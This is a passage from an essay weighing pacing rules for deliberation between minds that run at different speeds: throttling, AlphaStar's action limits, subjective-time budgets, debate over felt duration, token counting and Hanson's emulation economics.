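| Pauses C outside A's eight hours | about 11 months |
| Throttles C to a ratio of 1 | 24 hours |
| Throttles C to a ratio of 1 and pauses it outside A's eight hours | 8 hours |

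Only the last arrangement matches A's working day. A might even do slightly more thinking than C, by considering the question at dinner while C is off.

A throttle also has to specify the period over which it measures speed. C's ratio would average 1 if it ran at full speed for one millisecond of every second, or for 86 seconds of every day. A would never notice the first schedule. Under the second, C could save its 86 seconds until A had posted, then reply a minute and a half later with a day's thought behind its answer. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind had a public argument about a very similar problem.

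### AlphaStar's speed limit

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. The players don't take turns, so one who acts faster can control more units individually. Players measure this speed in actions per minute, and professionals average several hundred.

In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. Earlier programs had often taken thousands of actions per minute. DeepMind wanted a fairer comparison, so it based a set of limits on human play and had software discard any actions above them:

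| Period | Maximum rate per minute | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

These limits allowed 50 precisely aimed actions in five seconds, which no human could match in a battle. They also did not control timing within the five seconds, so AlphaStar could have taken all 50 actions in one second, a rate of 3,000 per minute, and none in the other four. Such a burst would have restricted its later play only slightly, because it could still take 250 actions in the other 55 seconds of the minute.

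DeepMind's *AlphaStar* announcement (24 January 2019) reported that the program averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional opponent, and had an average reaction time of 350 milliseconds. It attributed the wins to better decisions rather than "superior click-rate".

Many viewers disagreed. They spotted bursts of 900 and even 1,500 actions per minute, according to Irpan (2019), who works on machine learning and watched the broadcast. The game's counter can count one command several times, so these figures do not prove that AlphaStar broke its limits. But in the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar relied on Stalkers, which normally lose to the Immortals MaNa had built. It won by moving three groups of Stalkers in and out of range at the same time.

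Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at what the players were doing when they were fastest. In the second game, MaNa had a higher average speed (270 against 180) and five-second peak (615 against 495). But MaNa reached that peak early, by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the decisive battle.

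Korzekwa found that human professionals playing each other often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat but only about 200 to 350 in combat. Across the games AlphaStar won against MaNa, its lowest peak in combat was just under 500. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but thought this was harder to establish than many critics did.

One reason for caution is that in all ten games AlphaStar also had the advantage of seeing every visible part of the map at once, while the humans had to move a camera. MaNa later beat a version that had to use the camera, though DeepMind had trained that version for only seven days.

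Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players. Irpan thought everything DeepMind had said was true, but that the company had broken an "implicit contract". Viewers who had heard that the program played at human speed expected it to do nothing a human couldn't. Irpan suggested adding a limit on actions over a period as short as one second.

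DeepMind instead kept the five-second period and allowed fewer actions in it. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2019) gave the new limit as 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. The two limits are not exactly comparable. DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, explained that moving the camera now used up an action and that one action could count as up to three on the game's counter.

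AlphaStar now acted slightly faster on average than its human opponents, but its peaks were much lower. When it played as the Protoss, one of the game's three sides, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute and never exceeded 587. The humans averaged 165 and reached 1,814. AlphaStar still placed above 99.8% of ranked players. TLO, who had advised on the limits and was an author of the *Nature* paper, said that AlphaStar did not feel superhuman.

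Vinyals and colleagues also trained simplified versions under different limits and rated their strength against other programs. Halving the limit barely lowered the rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, but cutting it to a tenth lowered the rating to 1,145. Removing the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,392, possibly because the program practiced fine control during training instead of learning varied strategies.

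### What AlphaStar suggests about throttling

DeepMind limited AlphaStar's actions rather than its calculations, so the rule was closer to a contribution cap than to throttling. The dispute over its speed still shows why an average rate is a poor measure of useful speed. AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than TLO and MaNa because it acted less when little was happening, but it was faster than they were when speed decided the game.

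C could do the same under a throttle that measured its speed over a whole day. Measuring over a few seconds would prevent this, because then C could not save up much thinking for the moment after A spoke.

Even with a shorter period, one participant may get more out of each action, or each hour, than another. MaNa spent many actions flicking between groups. A probably spends part of every hour distracted, while C might not. Two minds with a speed ratio of 1 could therefore do different amounts of useful thinking.

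AlphaStar's critics may also have misunderstood the game. Irpan pointed out that older programs took thousands of actions per minute and still played far worse than professionals. Controlling units well takes many quick judgments about when to attack and when to retreat, and Irpan was impressed by how good AlphaStar's were. Some players went further and argued that professionals can press keys faster than they can decide which to press, so quickly choosing the right move is the main skill in StarCraft. If so, slowing the program's calculations to a human pace would remove much of the ability the game tests.

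This is less of a problem in deliberation. A group deciding whether to settle other stars gains little if C reaches the right answer before A finishes a sentence, but it loses something if C, slowed to a human pace, never reaches that answer.

### How people react to a slower machine

People who talk to a throttled mind may not know why it is slow. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how people react when a chatbot pauses on purpose. They analysed ten videos of counselling sessions to see when good listeners stay silent, then built a chatbot that chose a pause to suit each message. It answered a direct request for advice at once, waited two or three seconds before asking someone to clarify a vague remark, and could wait up to 16 seconds when someone described something very painful.

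Half of the 50 participants talked to this chatbot, and the other half talked to one that always answered as soon as it could. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Each participant had two conversations of at least ten minutes, one about career problems and one about relationships.

On seven-point scales, participants rated the pausing chatbot as more humanlike, smoother and more interactive in both conversations. In the career conversation they also rated it higher for listening (5.74 against 5.05) and for seeming to care about them (5.45 against 4.73). They did not have significantly more confidence in its competence. They used more emotional words with it and continued the conversation for more turns.

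The pauses may not explain all of this, because the pausing chatbot also had instructions about what to say in each situation. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall meaning of the two chatbots' replies, but that comparison could miss a well-timed question.

Some participants disliked the pauses. They expected a machine to be fast and took slowness as a sign of a weak model or a fault. One said, "If it is an intelligent robot, it should be able to respond quickly." A status bar showing that the chatbot was reflecting did not convince everyone. A throttled C could likewise seem less capable than it is, so the group should at least tell everyone about the throttle.

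Many of the participants who liked the pauses were mistaken too. They took the pauses as evidence of serious thought, but the software was only delaying the replies, and the model was no slower than the other one. A could not tell a throttled C from a C that had spent the same pause thinking at full speed.

### Keeping time

Minds that often talk to each other may settle at shared speeds without any rule, but running at the same speed does not guarantee that they can coordinate their timing. People learn a lot from timing in conversation, where a pause may mean that someone is hesitating, has finished or wants to be asked.

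Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) tested this skill in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, using a version of the card game *The Mind*. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and have to play all of them in ascending order without communicating or seeing each other's cards. Each player's only clue is how long the other waits. If the last card was 20 and your partner has waited a long time, your partner probably has no card in the twenties, and it may be safe to play your 34.

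The researchers paired 150 people and several AI models with simple programs that followed known strategies. Some of the models played through the same screen as the people, in real time. These models played as many cards correctly as the people did but took much longer.

People also adapted better to their partners. With one type of partner, people played too early on 18.8% of their cards in the first third of the game and on 12.6% in the last third. GPT-6's rate started lower but barely fell, from 9.5% to 9.4%. With a partner that drew conclusions from silence, people's rate fell from 14.6% to 10.7% and GPT-6's from 10.0% to 7.2%.

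Other models played by text. The researchers repeatedly told them how much time had passed and asked them to choose between playing and waiting. Asking every quarter of a second instead of every second could substantially change how long a model waited, even though each prompt stated the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models may have counted the prompts rather than the seconds. Larger models were less prone to this.

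This could matter for throttling, which changes how many steps a model takes per second. A throttled model might misjudge how long A had been silent, and giving it a clock might not fully correct the error. An emulation would probably cope better, because every part of its sense of time would slow by the same amount. But a card game with scripted partners is very different from a debate, where most of the information is in the words.

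### Freedom of thought

Throttling is a more serious intrusion than rounds and caps, because it restricts how much C may think rather than what C may say and when. People would be outraged if a government gave them a drug that slowed their thinking before a referendum, even if the drug made the debate more equal.

How much C would lose depends partly on how long it can go on running. Each hour it experienced would be as full as before, and it might be able to have the missing hours later. But if C spent ten days at a ratio of 1, its friends who stayed at 1,000 would live 27 years without it.

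Defenders of throttling can appeal to Bostrom and Shulman, who include freedom of thought among the rights that need adapting for AIs with superhuman capabilities. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person seems to have such capabilities. However, their comparison with campaign finance law supports caps better than it supports throttling, because a billionaire who has reached a spending limit is still free to think about the election all day and pay a hundred researchers to help.

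Two of their other propositions concern harm done by thinking. An AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them, so they say regulations may need to restrict harms that occur entirely in private thought. They also say an AI that can work out someone's inner thoughts from public behaviour could conceivably violate that person's privacy "merely by thinking". C might do something like this if it spent months modelling A to learn which arguments A could not resist.

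Both propositions concern particular harmful uses of thought, whereas throttling would slow all of C's thinking, including its search for errors in its own case. To counter the danger of persuasion, Bostrom and Shulman suggest measures such as special interfaces, or guardian AIs that protect people when they deal with very persuasive systems, which would leave the persuasive AI free to think. Defenders of throttling would have to show that such measures, together with rounds and caps, would not protect A well enough.

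C's consent would make throttling easier to justify. Chess players accept a clock, and nobody thinks the clock violates their rights. But a chess player loses little by declining the game. If the group is making a permanent decision that will also bind C, refusing the throttle means having no say in it. C's makers could also have designed it to consent. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is "not reliably sufficient" to protect even AIs as capable as a human adult, particularly when someone has engineered the consent.

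They also suggest that misaligned AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public. The group could extend this idea to C by letting it run at twice its usual speed for the ten days after the discussion, if the hardware allowed it. C would then catch up with its friends and regain the years it had missed, though too late to use them before the decision.

The operator could instead limit only C's thinking about the question under discussion. If the operator throttled C during sessions and let it run freely between them, C would lose much less, but it could spend the breaks preparing. A rule against thinking about the question in its free time would be very hard to enforce. C might not be able to obey it, since people often have ideas about a problem while trying to think about something else.

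C could instead send a copy of itself. The copy would run at a ratio of 1 and have no contact with the original until the discussion ended, while the original kept running at full speed. This would protect the original's freedom of thought and remove the preparation advantage, except for whatever C had worked out before making the copy. But if the copy is also a person, the objection applies to it too. The copy would need to consent, and the group would have to decide what happened to it afterwards.

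The objection also grows stronger the longer a throttle lasts. Ten days at a human pace might be a reasonable burden for an important vote, but MacAskill imagined a reflection of 10,000 years. A throttle lasting that long would set the pace of C's whole life, even if the rule applied only to the deliberation.

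## Giving each participant the same subjective time

Instead of slowing C down, the group could let it think at full speed and stop it once it had thought enough. Under a subjective-time budget, every participant gets the same allowance of subjective time, *S*, to spend on the question. Rearranging the formula for subjective time shows how long each of them needs to spend it:

wall-clock time needed = *S* ÷ speed ratio

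If *S* is ten days, as in the earlier example, A needs ten days, B eight hours and C a little over 14 minutes.

A throttled C would also get ten days of thought, but spread evenly over ten days. A budget works like a throttle that limits C's average speed over the whole discussion instead of over every few seconds. With a budget, C can save its thinking for the moments that matter most, as AlphaStar did, and still reply to A within a minute or two.

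A quick reply does less harm in a discussion than in StarCraft because A can take a day to answer it, provided the discussion lasts long enough. If the discussion closed after five days, A would have used only half the allowance, while B and C could have used all of theirs.

Even ten days would not be enough if *S* counted every hour, because A has to sleep and eat. The group might do better to set *S* at 80 hours of work. A would need ten eight-hour days for that, B 2 hours 40 minutes and C just under five minutes.

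### After the allowance runs out

With a ten-day allowance, C could use up all its time before A had finished reading the opening documents. C would then have none left to read or answer A's objections.

C would do better to ration its time. It could spend six subjective days on its opening case, which would take less than nine minutes of clock time, and save four for replies. If A then posted one objection a day for ten days, C could spend more than nine subjective hours on each reply.

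The operator would pause C between replies and restart it at the clerk's request whenever A posted something. As with throttling, C would miss most of what its fast-thinking friends did during those ten days. C could instead submit a final statement and leave, but then A could not ask C what the statement meant.

If C ran at full speed through a ten-minute live conversation with A, it would use up almost seven of its ten days, mostly waiting for A to finish sentences. At a speed ratio of 1, the same conversation would use ten minutes. A budget would therefore give C a reason to slow down whenever it talked to A, even if no rule required it to.

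### Water clocks and chess clocks

Courts in ancient Athens timed each side's speeches with a set amount of water, which ran out through a small tube as the litigant spoke. The amount depended on what was at stake. In the fourth century BC, each side got ten measures for the first speech and three for the second in a dispute over more than 5,000 drachmas, and five and two in a dispute over less than 1,000. Litigants could divide their time as they liked between telling their own story and attacking the other side's.

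An official stopped the water clock whenever the clerk read out a law or an affidavit, so litigants did not lose speaking time by relying on documents. A group using subjective-time budgets would have to decide whether reading counts. If it does, reading two rounds of 500-word messages from 1,000 participants would use up most of A's 80 hours. If it doesn't, C could think a lot while claiming to read.

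A chess clock is two clocks, one for each player, and each runs only during that player's turn. A player may spend a few seconds on a familiar opening move and half an hour on a critical position. Many tournaments also add an increment, such as 30 seconds per move, so that a player who has almost run out of time can still make obvious moves.

An increment would help in a discussion too. Each participant could start with five days of subjective time and receive another half day in each of ten rounds, for a total of ten days. C would get about seven minutes at the start and 43 seconds per round. Anyone who spent too much time on an opening statement could still answer later objections.

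Neither clock limits all of a participant's thinking. Litigants prepared their speeches before coming to court, and chess players think during their opponents' turns. This is fair enough when both sides think at about the same speed. But if C's clock stopped while A spent an hour on a reply, C would get nearly 42 subjective days of uncounted thinking. C's budget therefore has to cover all its thinking about the question, whoever's turn it is.

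The two clocks also depend on a minute being worth roughly the same to both sides. A subjective-time budget is meant to preserve this rough equality between A and C, which raises the questions of what subjective time is and why it should be equalized.

### Does felt time matter in itself?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked how long a fast emulation's prison sentence should be if it committed a crime. Four years by an ordinary clock would be 4,000 subjective years for C, while four subjective years would pass in about a day and a half. Terms of office raise the same problem. Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed a "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time", under which an experience's subjective duration is what counts when its duration matters in itself. They did not argue for the principle.

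The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that a pain is worse just because it feels longer, if it is equally intense and lasts equally long by the clock. In *Welfare and felt duration*, he argues that no known account of felt duration makes this plausible, though many people would accept it.

Mogensen first separates felt duration from judged duration. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective duration matters, it must be because of how the experience feels, and he considers two accounts of what that feeling is.

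One account is that time seems to slow down when people notice that their thoughts are moving fast compared with events around them. This might explain why people often report slow motion in accidents. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen finds the account attractive, but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts are moving faster. Faster thinking might make a pain more intense, for example by giving someone more time to dread it, but then the pain would be worse because of its intensity, not its felt duration.

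On the second account, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it fills more of them. Some evidence suggests that human vision works this way. People looking at a spinning disk in steady light can see it turn backwards, as wagon wheels seem to do in films. But Mogensen thinks a mind with continuous experience is also possible. If each unbroken stretch of experience counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

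More frames might still mean more pain if people were briefly unconscious between frames, because a faster frame rate could fill some of the gaps. But if the gaps were as long as the frames, filling them completely would only double the pain. For C's pain to be a thousand times as bad as A's, A would normally have to be conscious for only a thousandth of waking life. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, so felt duration still would not matter in itself.

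Many people find a thought experiment about simulations more convincing than any theory. Suppose engineers record everything that happens in Simone's brain throughout her life and later simulate it at several speeds. One simulation takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but each feels the same to the person living it. All these lives therefore seem to contain equal amounts of happiness and suffering.

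Mogensen replies that whether two lives feel the same depends on which moments one compares. If we compare them by the clock, the simulations differ, because after half an hour one person is middle-aged and the other a newborn. Comparing them by subjective time assumes that subjective time is the right measure. Nor is just any way of pairing up the moments good enough. If a mind with almost no memory feels an unchanging pain for one second, and another such mind feels it for two, every moment of the first can be paired with an identical moment of the second, yet two seconds of pain is surely worse.

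Mogensen also rejects the argument that the lives must be equal because the computer carries out the same computation each time. The standard mathematical model of computation specifies the order of the steps but not how long they take. He considers this a gap in the model, not evidence that time is irrelevant to experience.

Mogensen presents his case as a challenge to anyone with a better account, not as a proof. In the 2023 version of the paper, he also gave some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor felt time matters fundamentally.

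### A reply to Mogensen

In *The Subject in Subjective Time*, Kalish (2024) borrows an example from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a player lives a whole human life inside an arcade game in a few minutes. If people woke up in the arcade and learned that their lives so far had been such a game, few would accept that all their joys and sufferings counted for only a few minutes.

Kalish agrees with Mogensen that this intuition needs a justification, and accepts the account based on the speed of thought. The proposed justification starts from a distinction between two views of wellbeing. On the "container view", wellbeing is a quantity in the universe and people are where it happens to be. On the "subject view", it matters because it happens to somebody. A container theorist would naturally add up wellbeing over clock time:

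∫ *E*(*t*) d*t*

*E*(*t*) is how good or bad the experience is at time *t*. On the subject view, Kalish suggests, we should also ask how much of the subject each moment happens to. Speeding up a mind packs more of the subject into every second, so the sum becomes:

∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*

*T*′(*t*) is the rate at which the subject thinks. For C it would always be 1,000, so a minute of steady pain would count as 1,000 minutes.

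The formula depends on identifying a person with a stream of thought. When Kalish suggested this, Mogensen answered that people might just as well be their feelings, in which case the speed of thought would again seem irrelevant. Kalish replies that we measure other things in the brain by how much happens, not by how long it takes. A brain running at half speed takes twice as long to process the same amount of a hormone, but nobody would say it has processed twice as much. Experience might work the same way. Kalish finds this reply almost believable but incomplete, since consciousness may not be like a hormone.

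### From welfare to fairness

This dispute is about welfare, and Mogensen draws no conclusion about deliberation. But his argument would affect estimates of how much a pacing rule burdens C. If C stayed awake and bored at full speed for ten days, a defender of felt duration might count that as 27 years of boredom. Mogensen's argument casts doubt on that figure.

This objection weakens the case for equal budgets much less. C has an advantage in an argument because it can check more sources and test more objections, however long the work feels. If C became so absorbed that 1,000 days of research felt like an afternoon, A would still face 1,000 days of research. Nor would A gain anything from a dull afternoon that felt like a week. Fairness in deliberation seems to depend on the amount of reasoning, so the group could stop considering felt duration and still want a budget.

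One of Mogensen's doubts does apply here. The account based on the speed of thought refers to the amount of mental activity in a period, and he worries, following earlier philosophers, that mental activity may have no natural unit. Human minds are alike enough for rough comparisons. Comparing very different minds, he suggests, may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. A budget for A and an AI of unfamiliar design would require such a comparison.

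### What to count

The operator could count the steps C's processor carries out. This works well for two emulations that run on the same software, because each step then represents the same amount of brain activity. But suppose one emulation imitates every neuron in fine detail, and another uses a simplified version that behaves the same way with a hundredth of the steps. Given the same number of steps, the second would do 100 times as much thinking. Also, nobody knows how many processor steps correspond to an hour of A's thinking.

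Counting steps of reasoning comes closer to what matters, but people disagree about what counts as one step. A chess master may see at a glance what a beginner needs ten steps to work out.

For today's language models, tokens are the easiest thing to count, and they reflect difficulty to some extent. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compares how long people take over arithmetic problems with how many tokens models use on them. People took longer on the harder problems in all eight comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in six. They were also clearly slower when a sum written in digits required carrying, but not when it was written in words. The larger of the two models, GPT-OSS-120B, also used significantly more tokens on sums in digits that required carrying, at low, medium and high effort. So problems that take people more time may also take models more tokens,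 at least in arithmetic, but these results don't provide a rate for converting tokens into human time.

A model's tokens convert easily into its own wall-clock time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) multiplies the number of tokens by the seconds each one takes, with separate rates for reading and writing. Converting tokens into A's time is much harder. In 80 hours A could read about 1.5 million tokens but type only about 320,000, so a model's budget could vary almost fivefold depending on whether the group used A's reading speed or typing speed.

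Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used tokens as a clock in simulated discussions. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, they recreated foreign-policy experiments in which groups of people had discussed a crisis or a proposal before making a decision. A GPT-4o agent played each group member. In every round, all the agents saw the same chat history and decided at the same time whether to contribute or pass.

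The software estimated how much "subjective" time each agent had used by counting tokens. Prompt tokens stood for reading time, reasoning tokens for thinking time and message tokens for speaking time. It sorted the messages by when each agent would have finished, and used these times to limit participation. When time was short, agents were told that thinking used up limited time and that concise reasoning would give them more chances to speak.

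In five of six comparisons, changing the scenario shifted the simulated groups' decisions in the same direction as the human groups'. This does not show that the clock was accurate. Zhu and colleagues describe the token counts only as approximate measures. Every agent also ran on the same model, so a token represented about the same amount of thinking for each, which a group with different kinds of mind could not assume.

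### Equal budgets, unequal thought

Even among current AI models, the amount of thought per token varies greatly. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of six models on four benchmarks with practically no limit on tokens. Gemini-3-Flash used an average of 4,844 tokens per problem, while Qwen-3.6-Plus used 18,099. Tighter limits reduced accuracy much faster for some models than for others. However, the researchers applied these limits to answers the models had already written. A model that knew its limit in advance might have wasted fewer tokens.

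More thinking can make an answer worse. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports a test of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With no separate thinking stage and a limit of 256 tokens, the model got 87.0% right. With the thinking stage on, it did worse even when allowed 512 tokens. These limits were tiny, and the result might not hold for larger ones. But the researchers also found that the model sometimes reached the right answer, kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one.

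A mind may also use many tokens because it is stuck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that wrong answers took 23% more tokens than right ones on average across 25 models. GPT-5 averaged 11,856 tokens on wrong answers and 6,370 on right ones. Harder problems probably account for some of the difference, but a participant that uses its whole budget has not necessarily thought well.

Differences between minds could be much larger than this. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand subjective years, would ever reach a human insight. If C reasoned better than A as well as faster, ten days of its thinking might achieve as much as years of A's. Giving both the same subjective time would leave A with the advantage if C reasoned worse.

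A mind may also follow several lines of thought at once. Language models already do this when software has them solve a problem several times and picks the most common answer. In one set of measurements in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), a single attempt at a school mathematics problem took about 235 tokens, three attempts took 831 and five took 1,386. A token budget would count every attempt, but a budget based on elapsed time might not, because a computer can run them all at the same time.

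The same loophole would be enormous for C. If it ran 100 lines of thought side by side for its 14 minutes, each would get ten days of subjective time, and C would have done 1,000 days of thinking. (Making copies of itself would have much the same effect.) To prevent this, the group could divide the allowance among the lines:

wall-clock time needed = *S* ÷ (speed ratio × number of lines)

With 100 lines, C would use up its ten days in less than nine seconds.

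Adding up the time spent on each of C's parallel lines of thought may overstate how much thinking C has done. A hundred people who each think for an hour do not usually get as far as one person who thinks for a hundred hours, because each has to start from the beginning and some will repeat the same work. A's brain also does many things at once, and nobody proposes to count A's background thinking separately. The group would have to decide how much time to count for each parallel line, and the answer could depend on the problem. Parallel lines help more with searching a library than with a long proof in which each step depends on the last.

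The group could instead give every participant sample problems and allow more time to those who achieved less per hour. This would account for both wasteful tokens and parallel thought without defining a unit of thinking. But it would also give participants less time because they reason well. Correcting fully for these differences would cancel out C's ability along with its speed, although ability is a good reason to want C in the discussion.

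## Leaving speeds alone, and what pacing rules waste

C's speed, like its ability, is a reason to want it in the discussion. Suppose C would need 400 days of work to find a fatal flaw in the plan to settle other stars. At full speed, it would find the flaw in less than ten hours. Throttled to a ratio of 1, it would need more than a year, and with a budget of ten subjective days it would not find the flaw at all. A might then vote for a plan that C could have shown to be disastrous.

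An opponent of pacing rules could add that C's thinking does A no harm in itself. The group could let everyone think at full speed and protect A when the decision is made. After B and C finished arguing, A might get 30 days to read and question their conclusions. Nobody could take an irreversible step without A's consent, and anyone who later found a mistake could reopen the question. Patients have similar protection. They can take their time, get a second opinion and refuse the operation, without asking the surgeon to study less.

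These safeguards have gaps. A's veto depends on A's judgment, and C may have spent years working out what A finds convincing. A veto also favors whatever happens by default, which is dangerous if doing nothing is riskier than acting. The right to reopen a question does little good once the ships have left. C could also abuse that right by raising a new objection every minute, so a group that left thinking speeds alone would probably still need to cap objections.

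There is little evidence on how much speed alone would help C. In the game Four Bridges, faster models did no better than slower ones, but their speeds differed less than fourfold.

### Hanson on what speed costs

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) suggests what might happen if nobody regulated the speed of emulations. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Running C would then cost about as much as running 1,000 emulations at a ratio of 1. He expects emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed, which would make C ordinary and A very slow.

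In a separate analysis, Hanson considered when speed would be worth its price. One fast mind can do two jobs that would otherwise require two minds to keep talking, so a single very fast manager might fill the top thousand posts in a large firm, which would save many meetings. A deliberating group, however, needs the disagreements that come out in meetings.

Hanson also argued that the more important a negotiation or argument is, the more each side gains privately from out-thinking the other. He therefore expected leaders to run faster than their subordinates. But a private gain need not benefit the group. If both sides of an argument double their speed, both pay twice as much and neither gains an advantage. They may reason better, but each has an incentive to keep buying speed even when the better reasoning is no longer worth the cost. Hanson does not draw this conclusion, but a defender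 of pacing rules could use it to argue for a speed limit.

Minds that often talk to each other, however, benefit from running at similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster, with each cluster about eight times as fast as the one below. Emulations that often talked to humans would run near human speed. If the clusters were at 1, 8, 64, 512 and so on, C would be more than three clusters away from A.

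This tendency might make conversation easier without making the argument more equal, because C could still speed up to prepare. Hanson imagines slower emulations moving to faster hardware for meetings with their boss, but A has a biological brain and could not do the same.

The resulting society would be very unequal. Faster minds would tend to be richer, win arguments and hold the top jobs. They would also find it easier to hide their feelings from slower minds. Hanson also thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. If a group that included humans adopted such weights, C would have 1,000 of the 1,031 votes and A would have one.

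Hanson was predicting what competitive markets would produce, and he did not defend the result as fair. His analysis implied more inequality than he had expected. His work therefore gives little support to the view that leaving speeds alone would be good for A, unless A also had strong rights.

### Institutions that act at AI speed

A society could speed up its institutions instead of slowing the fast minds. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of a powerful company's AI system obtaining permits for a construction project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. Edelman and colleagues want democratic institutions that can react in time, and they warn that countries relying on human decision-making cycles may miss many of the benefits of AI and struggle to compete.

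An AI regulator could act quickly by using people's past preferences to guess what they would approve. Edelman and colleagues consider this only part of a solution, because such a regulator would not be accountable and people's preferences change. They would give AI representatives a fuller record of what people value, such as a "moral graph".

To build one, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion, and asks what they would consider when choosing a response. Someone who starts with a slogan may end up with a more useful criterion, such as whether the girl can talk to a mentor she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one criterion rather than another in that situation. Software combines these judgments to find the criteria the group considers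 wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own criterion did not win.

A could send AI representatives that can keep up with C. They could use such a graph to negotiate limits on the construction project in real time, and give reasons that people could check.

This would probably work best when mistakes are easy to reverse. A representative could suspend a permit within seconds and leave the final decision to people. It would be much riskier in a long reflection, where people may reach views far from any they have expressed before. Edelman and colleagues, writing about regulation, leave open how representatives could stay legitimate at speeds that "preclude real-time human oversight".

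### How much thinking the rules prevent

With no pacing rule, a ten-day discussion gives A 10 days of subjective time, B 300 and C 10,000, or 10,310 in all. If the operator throttles B and C to a ratio of 1, each participant gets 10 days and the total falls to 30 days. B loses 96.7% of its subjective time and C loses 99.9%. The group keeps about 0.3% of the original total.

The four rules differ greatly in how much idle capacity they create:

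| Rule | B's thinking | C's thinking | Idle capacity of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily synchronized rounds | 300 days | 10,000 days | None |
| Contribution cap | 300 days | 10,000 days | None |
| Throttling to a ratio of 1 | 10 days | 10 days | 99.7% |
| Budget of ten subjective days | 10 days | 10 days | 99.7% |

Rounds and caps don't leave B and C idle, because both can keep thinking while they wait. If the operator paused them during each reading period, from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m., the group would lose about two-thirds of its thinking.

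The table leaves out a different kind of waste. With daily rounds, C can think for 1,000 days between messages but learns nothing from B in that time. Without rounds, B could answer a question from C within minutes. Under a cap, C may reach conclusions that it has no room to explain.

### Why these figures overstate the loss

A throttled C needs only about a thousandth of its usual hardware, if Hanson is right about costs. The rest could do other work, such as medical research, so the world could still benefit from the thinking that the deliberation loses. The group could also use the spare hardware to run 999 more participants at human speed. This would restore all of C's lost thinking, but A would have to listen to all of them.

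A subjective-time budget requires the operator to pause C, which should also be cheap. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) describes Hanson's estimate of the speed of the slowest emulations. Halving a mind's speed halves its computing cost, but storing it costs the same at any speed. Hanson estimated that the two costs would be equal at about one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from one hundred-trillionth to one millionth.

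On the middle estimate, storing C for ten days would cost as much as running it at human speed for less than a ten-thousandth of a second. At the expensive end of the range, it would cost as much as running it for just under a second. These figures assume that the prices of computing and memory, relative to each other, are roughly the same as in 2015. Pausing would cost far more if the operator had to keep C's hardware free in case A posted something.

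The lost thinking may also have been worth less than one would guess from the raw totals. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, gained about the same amount of accuracy on competition mathematics with each tenfold increase in the computing power it used to think. If C followed this pattern, raising the ratio from 1 to 10 would help as much as raising it from 100 to 1,000.

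Throttling C to a ratio of 30 would then remove 97% of its thinking but keep about half the benefit of running at 1,000. C would also keep about half its advantage over A. A group that wanted both good answers and a fair contest would have to give up some of each.

Newer models can make better use of long thinking. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026), James Tillman argues that early reasoning models stopped improving once they thought for longer than they had in training. He thinks leading models began to overcome this limit around the end of 2025, at least in some fields.

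Tillman describes an experiment in which one small model trained in the usual way, with up to 24,000 tokens of thinking per problem. Its score on a mathematics competition levelled off at roughly 30% at about that length. Another model learned to work in chunks, keeping only the end of its notes from each chunk. Its score was still improving at 128,000 tokens, where it reached about 35%.

He also reports Toby Ord's comparison, with large margins of error, of the gains people and AI models get from thinking longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many tokens to improve as much as a person does by thinking ten times as long. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, needed only 46 times as many. If these ratios held at every scale, a thousandfold increase in thinking would help the older model about as much as thinking 15 times as long helps a person, and the newer model about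 as much as thinking 64 times as long. An emulation should benefit from extra time as much as the original person would, so the discount might not apply to C at all.

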